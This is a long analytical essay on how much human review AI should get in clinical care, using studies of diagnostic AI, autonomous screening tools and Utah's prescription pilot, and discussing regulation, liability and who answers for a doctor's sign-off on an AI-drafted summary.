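These experiments favour the AI because all the relevant information is in the text. A doctor who reads the same text can add little and may introduce mistakes. On the ward, Mr Dalby's surgeon knows that one edge of the join bled poorly, and a doctor can press on his abdomen. Approval should help most when the approver has information that the software lacks, but experiments with written cases cannot test this.

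Clinicians and AI may also make the same mistakes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with AI suggestions on the screen and 62.3% of the time without them. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

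The gap between 55.8% and 38.8% could be due to chance. But the second figure suggests that approval has limits, because a doctor who would have made the same mistake has no reason to reject it. The cases were deliberately difficult, so the overlap may be smaller in ordinary practice. The unaided doctors also had no reference books or websites, which made the AI look more helpful than it would in a normal surgery. One of the three authors works for Medsys AI, which makes the tool.

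Less evidence exists about how often clinicians rescue errors in real care. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an LLM in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. The LLM made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians adopted them fully or partly in 59% of those cases. That implies a rescue rate of about 41%, close to the 40% in the invented hospital. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

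### AMIE with real patients

AMIE has since interviewed patients in a clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) recruited 100 people with urgent-care appointments at a primary-care practice in Boston. This version of AMIE could tell patients about possible diagnoses, but a physician watched every conversation live and could stop it.

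None of the physicians needed to stop a conversation. They intervened briefly in three, once to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct the date of an operation. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the version published in *The Lancet*, reports one hallucination and five clarifications.

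Ninety-eight patients went on to see a clinician. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of them, and its first choice was right for 56%. Physicians who compared treatment plans without knowing their source rated AMIE's and the clinicians' plans about equally safe and appropriate, but rated AMIE's less practical and cost-effective.

The 90% figure may be too high. No test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the patients, so a clinician's judgement served as the correct answer, and the treating clinician had received AMIE's list before the appointment.

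Clinic staff had ruled out emergencies before anyone used AMIE, and the patients all had a single complaint, spoke English and used a computer. Even in this group, 100 conversations without a safety stop are too few to rule out rare harm.

The study did not test asynchronous oversight, because the supervisors were present throughout, but it suggests that later approval could fail if clinicians don't get to read the case. In 16 of 60 questionnaires, the treating clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. A system that depends on a clinician's approval must therefore withhold its advice until the clinician has opened the case, as g-AMIE does.

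Google has also built a newer system called an AI co-clinician. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports a simulation of 120 telemedicine visits in which experienced doctors still did better than the system, particularly at spotting critical warning signs and guiding physical examinations. No clinical trial of g-AMIE's asynchronous arrangement seems to have reported results.

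### Four uses with less review

Some health services already let software act with less human review, or none. The tasks are much narrower than a consultation.

| Use | What the software decides | What a person still handles | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for diabetic retinopathy | Refer now, or screen again in a year | Positive results and unreadable images | In routine use; first authorised in the United States in 2018 |
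| Reporting normal chest X-rays | Whether an X-ray is clearly normal | Every other X-ray | One product approved in Europe in 2022; mostly retrospective evidence |
| Mammography in the MASAI trial | Whether one or two radiologists read the images | Every mammogram | Trial complete; final results in 2026 |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | Whether to renew an existing prescription | Complex cases and, in the first phase, every recommendation | Pilot |

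Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. With the system now called LumineticsCore, clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes and the software decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. In the trial that led to its authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) found that it detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

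The software missed about one patient in eight who needed a referral, and nobody reviews a negative result. That is tolerable partly because the disease usually progresses slowly, the patient should return in a year, and the realistic alternative is often no screening. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned young people with diabetes to either an AI examination during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of those referred. Requiring a specialist to approve each image would bring back some of the delay the software removes.

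Software clears a chest X-ray without a radiologist only when it gives a very high probability that the X-ray is normal. Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran one such product, ChestLink, on X-rays from 1,529 patients in Denmark. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal ones, compared with 72.3% in the original radiology reports. Because the threshold for clearing an X-ray was so strict, it could clear only 28% of the normal ones, or 8% of the total. In a later study of a different product, the same group found that the AI's misses were on average more serious than the radiologists'. A hospital should therefore look at which abnormalities the software misses as well as how many.

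The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.0 in the control group.

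Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore compared interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and include those that radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, so having one radiologist instead of two read low-risk mammograms did not lead to more missed cancers. A radiologist still read every image, so MASAI supports dropping the second reader for most women but did not test dropping both.

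### What Utah's reviewers have agreed to

The Utah pilot is the closest of the four to an ordinary medical decision. Doctronic's software reviews a patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and decides whether to renew a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed. It cannot start a new medicine or change a treatment plan. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the pilot covers about 190 drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) explains that Utah had to waive some legal requirements to allow the pilot. The federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

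Physicians were still reviewing every recommendation when Utah published five months of results from its AI prescribing pilot, despite the publicity about autonomous prescribing. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a blood test, for the rest. They thought 31% of the escalations were overcautious.

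Out of every 100 requests, the software would have renewed six or seven prescriptions that a physician wanted to look into first. Nobody has reported how many of those patients needed the extra check. That number would show whether the physicians were mostly catching errors or mostly delaying safe renewals, though ordering an unnecessary blood test is a fairly minor mistake.

Physicians may approve a wrong renewal, so the 91% agreement rate does not measure accuracy either. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

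Published accounts also differ on when physician approval can be dropped. Becker's Hospital Review says physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the software renews drugs in that class by itself. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) refers instead to the first 250 patients. With 250 patients spread over 192 drugs, reviewers would see some drugs once or not at all. Even 250 renewals in one class without a serious error would be compatible with a true serious-error rate of up to 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals.

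The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had not heard about the agreement in advance, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects. The state emphasised in its reply that physicians were still reviewing every case. That answers the objection for the first phase, but not for the later phase, when physicians stop reviewing every case.

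Whether human approval can be dropped depends heavily on what patient information the software can access. A blood-pressure tablet may be safe to renew unless a recent blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. Without that access, the software and its reviewer may both rely on what the patient remembers to mention.

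The experiment is growing before these questions have been answered. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

### The argument that LLMs are not ready

Sivanathan and colleagues argue that LLMs cannot yet safely triage new patients (decide how urgently they need care) without a clinician. Developers train LLMs to continue text with probable words and to be helpful. But safe triage requires looking for dangerous possibilities even when they are improbable, and asking about symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned.

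Sivanathan and colleagues give the example of a woman who reports a headache but doesn't say that it peaked within seconds, which would suggest bleeding around the brain. When researchers removed up to 80% of the relevant information from 1,000 simulated headache consultations, the rate at which an LLM identified that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. Sivanathan and colleagues also cite an experiment with 1,298 members of the public. LLMs identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of written scenarios, but people who used the same LLMs identified it less than 34.5% of the time.

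That experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The broader criticism holds up well, because AMIE's clinic study excluded the patients for whom triage is most dangerous. Eight of the 13 authors list an affiliation with Atman Labs, an AI company that may benefit if hospitals conclude that ordinary LLMs are not enough. This is a reason to treat the argument with care but not to dismiss it, since readers can check it against the studies it cites.

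One study that Sivanathan and colleagues criticize found that an autonomous primary-care system agreed with the clinician's diagnosis in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters. The figure covers only cases in which the system's confidence passed a threshold, and agreement was 87.0% in the others. Sivanathan and colleagues are right that the higher figure doesn't apply to all patients. But a threshold could be a sensible safeguard if the system keeps using it in practice and sends everyone below it to a clinician, as the chest X-ray software does.

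The audit by Chen, Jiang and colleagues is newer and covers 300 cases and seven AI systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. In the cases from a Chinese cardiology department, the systems often reached an acceptable final diagnosis. But in 55.2% of those successes, they had made at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, usually by omitting something urgent or settling on a diagnosis too soon. The physicians and the LLM that rated the decisions knew the final diagnosis, which may have made them stricter despite instructions to guard against hindsight. Doctors' decisions might also look worse under such scrutiny. One of the two corresponding authors works for a technology company.

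Together, these papers make a good case against letting an LLM manage a new or seriously ill patient alone. They provide much less evidence about tasks like retinal screening, where the input is a standard photograph and the software has only a few possible answers.

### Choosing how much to review

The amount of review a task needs should depend on how severe an error could be, whether staff could reverse it, how easily a reviewer could spot it, how much time there is, and how well the system and its reviewers have performed.

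The value of having a person catch an AI error depends on how severe and reversible the harm would be. If the software misses a patient's retinopathy, the next screening can still catch it, but if it misses a severe penicillin allergy, the first dose may kill the patient.

Reviewers catch more errors when the software's output is easy to check. A doctor can compare an antibiotic order with the patient's allergies and culture result in under a minute, but she cannot easily confirm that a two-page summary leaves nothing out. Requiring a signature gives little protection against a severe error that reviewers rarely notice. In that case, the hospital should either not use the software for that decision or have the clinician decide before she sees its advice.

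Waiting for approval can harm the patient. For example, a pump that adjusts a blood-pressure drug every few minutes would be of little use if a nurse had to approve each change.

Measured performance means the values of *a*, *r* and *o* for the hospital's own patients, separated by severity. Until a hospital has these values, it should review every output that could cause serious harm. It can check only a sample when errors are rare, mostly minor and easy to correct. It can drop case-by-case review entirely when the task is narrow, the system reliably passes uncertain cases to a person, and reviewers have not been improving results.

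For Mr Dalby, these criteria might lead to the following arrangements. They are judgements, and no trial has tested them as a set.

| Decision | Arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reopening his abdomen | Surgeon decides, with or without AI advice | Severe and irreversible, and she can examine him |
| Changing his antibiotic after the culture result | Doctor approves every order | An error could kill him, and checking is quick |
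| Transfer summary | Doctor approves every summary and checks the allergy, pending results and surgeon's concerns separately | Omissions are dangerous and hard to see |
| Reminder that his culture result is due | Staff check a sample | A needless reminder does little harm |
| Small changes to a blood-pressure infusion | Pump acts and a nurse monitors | Changes are frequent, and the effect shows within minutes |

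The sample used to check reminders must also include patients who received none. Otherwise, staff would find needless reminders but not missing ones, which could leave an infection untreated.

### Monitoring after deployment

When a hospital stops reviewing every case, it loses its routine way of noticing that the software has got worse. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose monitoring what they call capabilities, such as summarising, across all the tasks that use them. Suppose a hospital uses one LLM for discharge summaries, clinic notes and patient instructions, and each occasionally leaves something out. The omissions may look random within each task, but together they may show that the LLM drops information whenever a record exceeds a certain length. The hospital can then fix the problem for all three tasks.

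Kellogg and colleagues suggest two stages of checking. Automated tools, including other LLMs, would screen a large number of outputs, and people would review those the tools flag. The researchers expect hospitals will still need human oversight of the particular task for very high-risk uses.

When people review only flagged outputs, they can miss serious errors in the rest. The experiments on clinical notes showed that LLM checkers are poor at finding omissions, and Chen, Jiang and colleagues found that their LLM judge differed from clinicians most on potential harm. People should therefore also review a random sample of unflagged outputs. If 1% of these contain a serious error, a reviewer who checks 100 has a 37% chance of finding none. Checking about 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

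Patient outcomes can reveal errors that reviewers miss. Screening programmes already track interval cancers, and an eye clinic could re-examine some of the patients the software cleared. Utah could look for hospital visits and drug reactions after prescription renewals. Doctronic sends the state monthly reports, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but the published results mainly cover whether physicians agreed with the AI.

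A hospital also needs to know when the software changes. Halfway through the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues replaced AMIE's underlying model with a smaller, faster one because the original was too slow. They expected little loss of quality, and a physician was watching every conversation. A supplier could make the same change to an unsupervised system without telling the hospital, so contracts should require notice and a period of renewed review. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns that suppliers may also expand the scope of an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it received at first.

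Finally, the hospital should decide in advance which results would make it bring back human approval, and who has the authority to order this. Bringing back approval is possible only if enough staff can still do the work, so Kellogg and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI.

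## Who answers for a handover or a sign-off

Suppose the AI draft of Mr Dalby's transfer summary wrongly states that his blood culture was negative. A doctor signs it at the end of her shift without opening the laboratory system. The ward staff stop his antibiotics, and he becomes seriously ill. How far she should answer for this depends partly on what her signature meant. A signature on a clinical document can mean four things.

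| Possible meaning | For Mr Dalby's summary | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone checked the content | A doctor compared the summary with his record | Compare the two and flag differences |
| The signer had authority | The hospital lets this doctor approve transfers | Confirm her identity and role |
| The signer accepts responsibility | She will answer questions about the summary and correct it | Record that she accepted |
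| Someone can be held liable | A court can order a person or organisation to compensate him | Keep the evidence |

Here the doctor had authority and accepted responsibility, but she did not check the culture. Ward staff could not know that, because her signature does not show how long she spent on the summary. To decide liability, a court would look beyond the signature and ask whether she took reasonable care and whether her lapse injured the patient. If she is an employee, her hospital is usually liable for her negligence too.

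Doctors with the authority to sign off on decisions can do so in large numbers without checking each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a case. Cigna disputed the account.

### Why a program cannot sign for itself

Software can do some of the checking, and it may be better than a tired doctor at tasks like matching a drug against an allergy, but it cannot at present hold a clinician's licence. Licensing boards examine and discipline clinicians and can end their careers, which gives them a personal reason to take care, whereas a hospital that suspends a program only stops using a product.

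A program cannot take over a clinician's duty of care either. A doctor who takes on a patient owes him reasonable skill and attention, but the law does not treat a program as something that can owe or break such a duty. If the program injures Mr Dalby, his lawyers must look for a clinician, a hospital or a supplier to sue.

Legislatures could change some of this. A bill introduced in the US Congress in January 2025 would let AI qualify as a prescriber. Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription pilot, has malpractice insurance covering its software, so an injured patient may have a source of compensation even where no doctor signed. But insurance pays after an injury and does not give a ward nurse someone to call at night about a summary that makes no sense.

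### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, including amendments up to July 2026. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system safely.

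Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks and autonomy. It does not generally require a human in the loop, so a nurse who watches a pump and can stop it may be enough. People must confirm each output only for certain biometric identifications, which generally need confirmation by two people.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is arguably more useful to the doctor who signs than Article 14, because the hospital, not the supplier, sets her workload and rank. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for concentrating on suppliers when automation bias also comes from design and the work setting. Knowing about the bias will not help the doctor much if she has four minutes to review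 eight summaries.

None of these duties applies yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already regulate. Annex III includes emergency triage systems, so the December 2027 date applies to them. The Act as adopted in 2024 put medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale in the later group. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly, so their position is less certain.

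Annex III does not list clinical documentation, so a program that only summarises Mr Dalby's notes is probably not high-risk, unless its supplier intends it to inform diagnosis or treatment, which would tend to make it a medical device.

### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the main question is whether the software is a medical device, since the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. Congress excluded some decision support from the definition in 2016, and the FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions it interprets are law. To escape regulation as a device, software for clinicians must:

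- not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors
- work from medical information, such as notes, laboratory results and guidelines
- support or recommend, without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement
- enable the clinician to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it

For the last condition, the FDA recommends that suppliers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they developed it and how well it performed in testing. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing or corrupted data. A risk score alone, like the one Duke's nurses had to pass on, would not meet this standard.

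The FDA also excludes urgent decisions from the exemption, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not defined when a decision is "time-critical". A warning that Mr Dalby may collapse tonight surely counts, but it is less clear whether a suggestion to change his antibiotic this afternoon does.

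Software that analyses the patient's pulse is a device if a sensor records the pulse continuously. If a nurse takes it on her rounds, the pulse is ordinary medical information, and using it would not by itself make the software a device. The FDA would probably not actively regulate the program that suggests an antibiotic if the program relied on the patient's symptoms and earlier treatment and left the decision to a doctor, since the agency gives a similar example.

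Summaries are mostly exempt as well. The FDA's examples of functions that can qualify for the exemption include patient summaries, such as discharge papers, and software that gathers the instructions, medicines and follow-up for a clinician to put into those summaries. An AI-drafted handover would presumably qualify on the same terms.

The test depends on what the supplier intends the clinician to be able to do, not on whether she does it, so a summary with links to every source could pass even if no doctor on the ward ever clicked one.

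### California's rule on insurance refusals

California has a much more direct rule about who must decide, but it applies to insurers. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

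If Mr Dalby were in California and his insurer's software judged another week in hospital unnecessary, a qualified person would have to consider his case before the insurer could refuse to pay. The prohibition covers refusals, delays and changes, so software could still approve the week by itself. That makes sense if the main danger is that insurers will refuse care to save money. Unlike a simple signature requirement, the statute also lists what the reviewer must consider. This would be difficult to enforce, because a regulator would have to find out whether the reviewer had actually considered these things.

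| Rule | Does it cover an AI-drafted handover summary? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Probably not if the software only condenses the record; possibly if it is meant to guide treatment |
| FDA device regulation | Usually not; yes if the software analyses monitor signals or is meant for urgent decisions |
| California's insurance rule | No |
| Federal rules on American hospital records | Yes, for entries in the record, which the responsible person must authenticate |
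| Professional standards and negligence law | Yes, whoever or whatever wrote the draft |

The shift handover is the least regulated document because some hospitals treat it as a working note and do not keep it in the permanent record. California also requires a clinic that sends a patient AI-written clinical information to say that AI wrote it, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed it. Mr Dalby's discharge instructions would fall under that rule, but the summary sent to his general practitioner would not.

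### The argument for requiring approval

Reviewers catch some errors, though often fewer than hospitals assume. Requiring a doctor's approval also has benefits beyond the number of errors caught. A doctor who will have to explain the summary has a reason to read it, and a patient who is harmed has someone to ask about it. The patient can also bring a claim under existing negligence law without first having to prove how an LLM works.

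Requiring a doctor's approval for every summary also slows hospitals down, because they cannot issue more summaries than their doctors can sign. This limit is a real protection if doctors refuse to sign summaries they haven't read, but it gives almost no protection if they sign everything.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish, the anthropologist who studied Duke's sepsis calls, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can protect the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame.

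One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made mistakes and took much of the blame, although the panel's designers had helped to mislead them.

The doctor who signed Mr Dalby's summary was in a similar position. The draft listed the culture as negative, just as the light had indicated to the operators that the valve was shut. The supplier had chosen how the LLM described early results, and the hospital had chosen how many summaries she would approve before going home. Yet the audit log contains her name and the minute she clicked, so she is much easier to identify than the people who made those choices.

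Elish's concept describes a pattern in a few well-chosen accidents but does not show how often the pattern occurs. It also fits some sign-offs better than others. An operator in a nuclear emergency had minutes to interpret a confusing panel. A doctor with time to spare and the laboratory report one click away has considerable control over a summary, and blaming her for not checking it against the report would be fair. Blaming her becomes less fair as she has less time and the error becomes harder to see.

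### Oversight as an excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency that bought it avoid responsibility.

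The FDA's exemption shows how this could happen in medicine. Software can avoid device regulation partly because a clinician can review its advice. If she reviews it badly, the patient has no effective safeguard, because no regulator examined the product before sale either. A hospital can reason the same way if it buys a summariser that often omits facts, then reassures its board that a doctor approves every draft.

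Green wrote about governments, whose algorithms may affect people who never meet the official involved. Mr Dalby's doctors can examine him and often have information the software lacks. This difference weakens the claim that human review cannot work, but it does not answer the point about excuses.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the same approach for the Act. A hospital could adopt most of this approach by measuring how many flawed drafts its doctors correct, and only then relying on their signatures.

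Defenders of approval can rightly reply that no committee will notice that this patient's culture is still pending. Hospitals therefore need both kinds of oversight. The committee can decide whether the tool is good enough to use and how many drafts one doctor can review, but only someone who knows the patient or has his record open can correct an individual summary.

### Making hospitals and suppliers answer too

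The hospital and the software maker can be liable as well as the doctor. A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own failures in choosing equipment or staffing a ward. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, and the maker cannot exclude this liability by contract. The directive applies whether or not the software is a medical device, so it could cover a handover summariser that falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules.

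The patient would still have to show that the software was defective and caused his injury. A supplier might argue that every summariser makes some errors and that it had told the hospital to have a doctor check each draft.

American suppliers can make a similar argument in some product liability cases, because courts often accept that a manufacturer met its duty to warn patients by warning the physician. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, advise hospitals to negotiate who pays when a tool fails, because suppliers try to shift the risk to their customers. The doctor who signs usually takes no part in that negotiation and may never see the contract.

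Spreading responsibility can also cause delay. If the doctor, the hospital and the supplier each blame the others, Mr Dalby may wait years for an answer. One solution is to name a clinician who answers for his summary and a manager who answers for the tool.

### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Two experiments suggest that doctors may have a legal reason to accept AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor choosing a cancer patient's drug dose with advice from an AI system. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor followed or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm.

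Participants judged doctors more favourably for giving the standard dose and for following the AI's advice. So when the AI recommended the standard dose, accepting the advice was clearly safer for the doctor. But when it recommended an unusual dose, doctors who rejected it and gave the standard one gained no clear protection.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) described a radiologist who was sued after missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table gives the share of participants who thought he had failed in his duty of care.

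| Version of the story | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| He used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it and he disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Contradicting an AI that turned out to be right made him look considerably worse. Making the same mistake as the AI did not clearly help him, since the small differences from the version without AI could be due to chance. Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong, at least in the brain bleed case.

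Participants in both experiments read a brief story alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. Most claims never reach a jury, and neither experiment involved a handover. Still, a doctor who believes that juries think as these participants did may follow advice she doubts.

The same problem could arise with software that lists possible omissions from a summary. If a doctor dismisses ten warnings and only one of them was correct, the log will show that the software warned her about a real omission and she ignored it. A hospital that uses such a tool should record how often its warnings are false, because without that figure her decision will look much more careless than it was.

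### Nurses who check and overrule software

Nurses' organisations claim a right to overrule AI. HIT Consultant reports that the American Nurses Association wants nurses to have final authority in all care decisions and considers opaque systems incompatible with professional accountability. National Nurses United, the American union, claims the right to override AI decisions only within a nurse's scope of practice. This narrower claim is closer to how wards work, because Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give intravenous fluids to a dialysis patient, could decline a dangerous order but could not prescribe the alternative.

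The AI Now Institute's November 2026 report on nursing collects accounts from nurses. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' errors. Their composite nurse, Susan, had asked for a shift off but is working it because all week she could find nobody able to override the scheduling software.

According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), the researchers gathered this material through eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states, held between April and June, and a workshop with about 60 nurses in September. All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United, which campaigns against the way hospitals use AI. The researchers acknowledge they cannot tell how common the experiences are.

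One of the 16, a psychiatric nurse in Missouri whom the report calls Luke, said that nobody at his workplace could change the schedules produced by Timpani, the software used by the hospital company HCA. He could reach the team in charge of it only through an app. HCA replied that its nurse leaders can change or override schedules when patients need it, and that 16 union members were not a reasonable measure of the tool. Both accounts could be true if managers can change schedules but ward staff have never seen them do it. Another nurse, in Nevada, said that a remote worker now watched patients in five facilities who were at risk of falling, and that he didn't know how many patients that was. If one of them fell, the nurse could hardly judge whether the remote worker had been careless or overloaded.

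Wells and Park take a clear political position. They reject the idea of a nursing shortage, blame cost-cutting for thin staffing, and treat AI as a question of who holds power. Their position probably influenced which stories they collected, so the report is good evidence that these problems occur, but not of how often.

TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* covers a poll of 202 American nurses by Black Book, a market-research firm, in August 2026. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI. More than half (57%) had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, 55% spent more time validating or correcting AI outputs, and a third were less willing to report a near miss. The poll was small, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to answer it. But a nurse with the formal authority to overrule the software may still rarely do so if it means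 extra paperwork and a conversation with a manager.

Checking a handover can matter a great deal. Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse and union leader, noticed that an automated handover had left out a patient's medication, and found the drug elsewhere in the chart. He prefers to talk to someone who has looked after the patient, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘I don’t ever trust Epic to be correct’*. His hospital said it has no generative AI tools, so the omission may have come from ordinary software, but he would have had to check the chart either way.

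### What a signer needs

It is fair to hold a clinician responsible for an error if she could reasonably have prevented it. She can prevent an error in an AI-drafted summary only if she has the authority, time and information to do so.

She must be able to change or reject the draft, or write the summary herself, and to delay a non-urgent transfer while she checks something. Managers should not count her corrections against her. If a safe decision is beyond her role, as it was for Hart, she needs a named colleague who has the authority and will answer the phone.

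Suppose a clinician has eight summaries to approve, and checking the allergies, pending results and medicines in each takes four minutes. She needs 32 minutes. If the rota leaves her only ten minutes, she can check two properly, and the hospital has in effect decided that nobody will check the other six.

She also needs to know when the software wrote the draft, which records it used, how far back it searched and what it tends to get wrong. She may need more than an average error rate. *AI Charting Tools Show Racial Bias and Make Errors* reports that AI scribes, which write notes from consultations, had significantly higher error rates for Black patients. A doctor who knew that could check those patients' notes more carefully.

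Applied to Mr Dalby, this suggests the following division. It is an ethical judgement, and a court might decide differently.

| What went wrong | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|
| The draft called the culture negative, and the doctor had time to open the report but didn't | The doctor who signed |
| She had ten minutes for eight summaries and had told her manager | The hospital |
| The draft left out his allergy because the hospital never connected the allergy list, and nobody told her | The hospital |
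| The supplier changed the LLM without notice, and omissions became more common | The supplier, and the hospital if it had stopped monitoring |
| The summary left out the worry about the join because the surgeon never mentioned it | The surgeon, not the doctor who signed |

Hospitals could also make signatures more specific. Instead of pressing a single "Confirm" button, the doctor could mark which items she compared with the record. The ward would then know that she had checked Mr Dalby's allergy and medicines but not his culture, and could ring the laboratory before stopping his antibiotics. Some doctors would no doubt tick every box out of habit, so leaving a box blank should not block the transfer.
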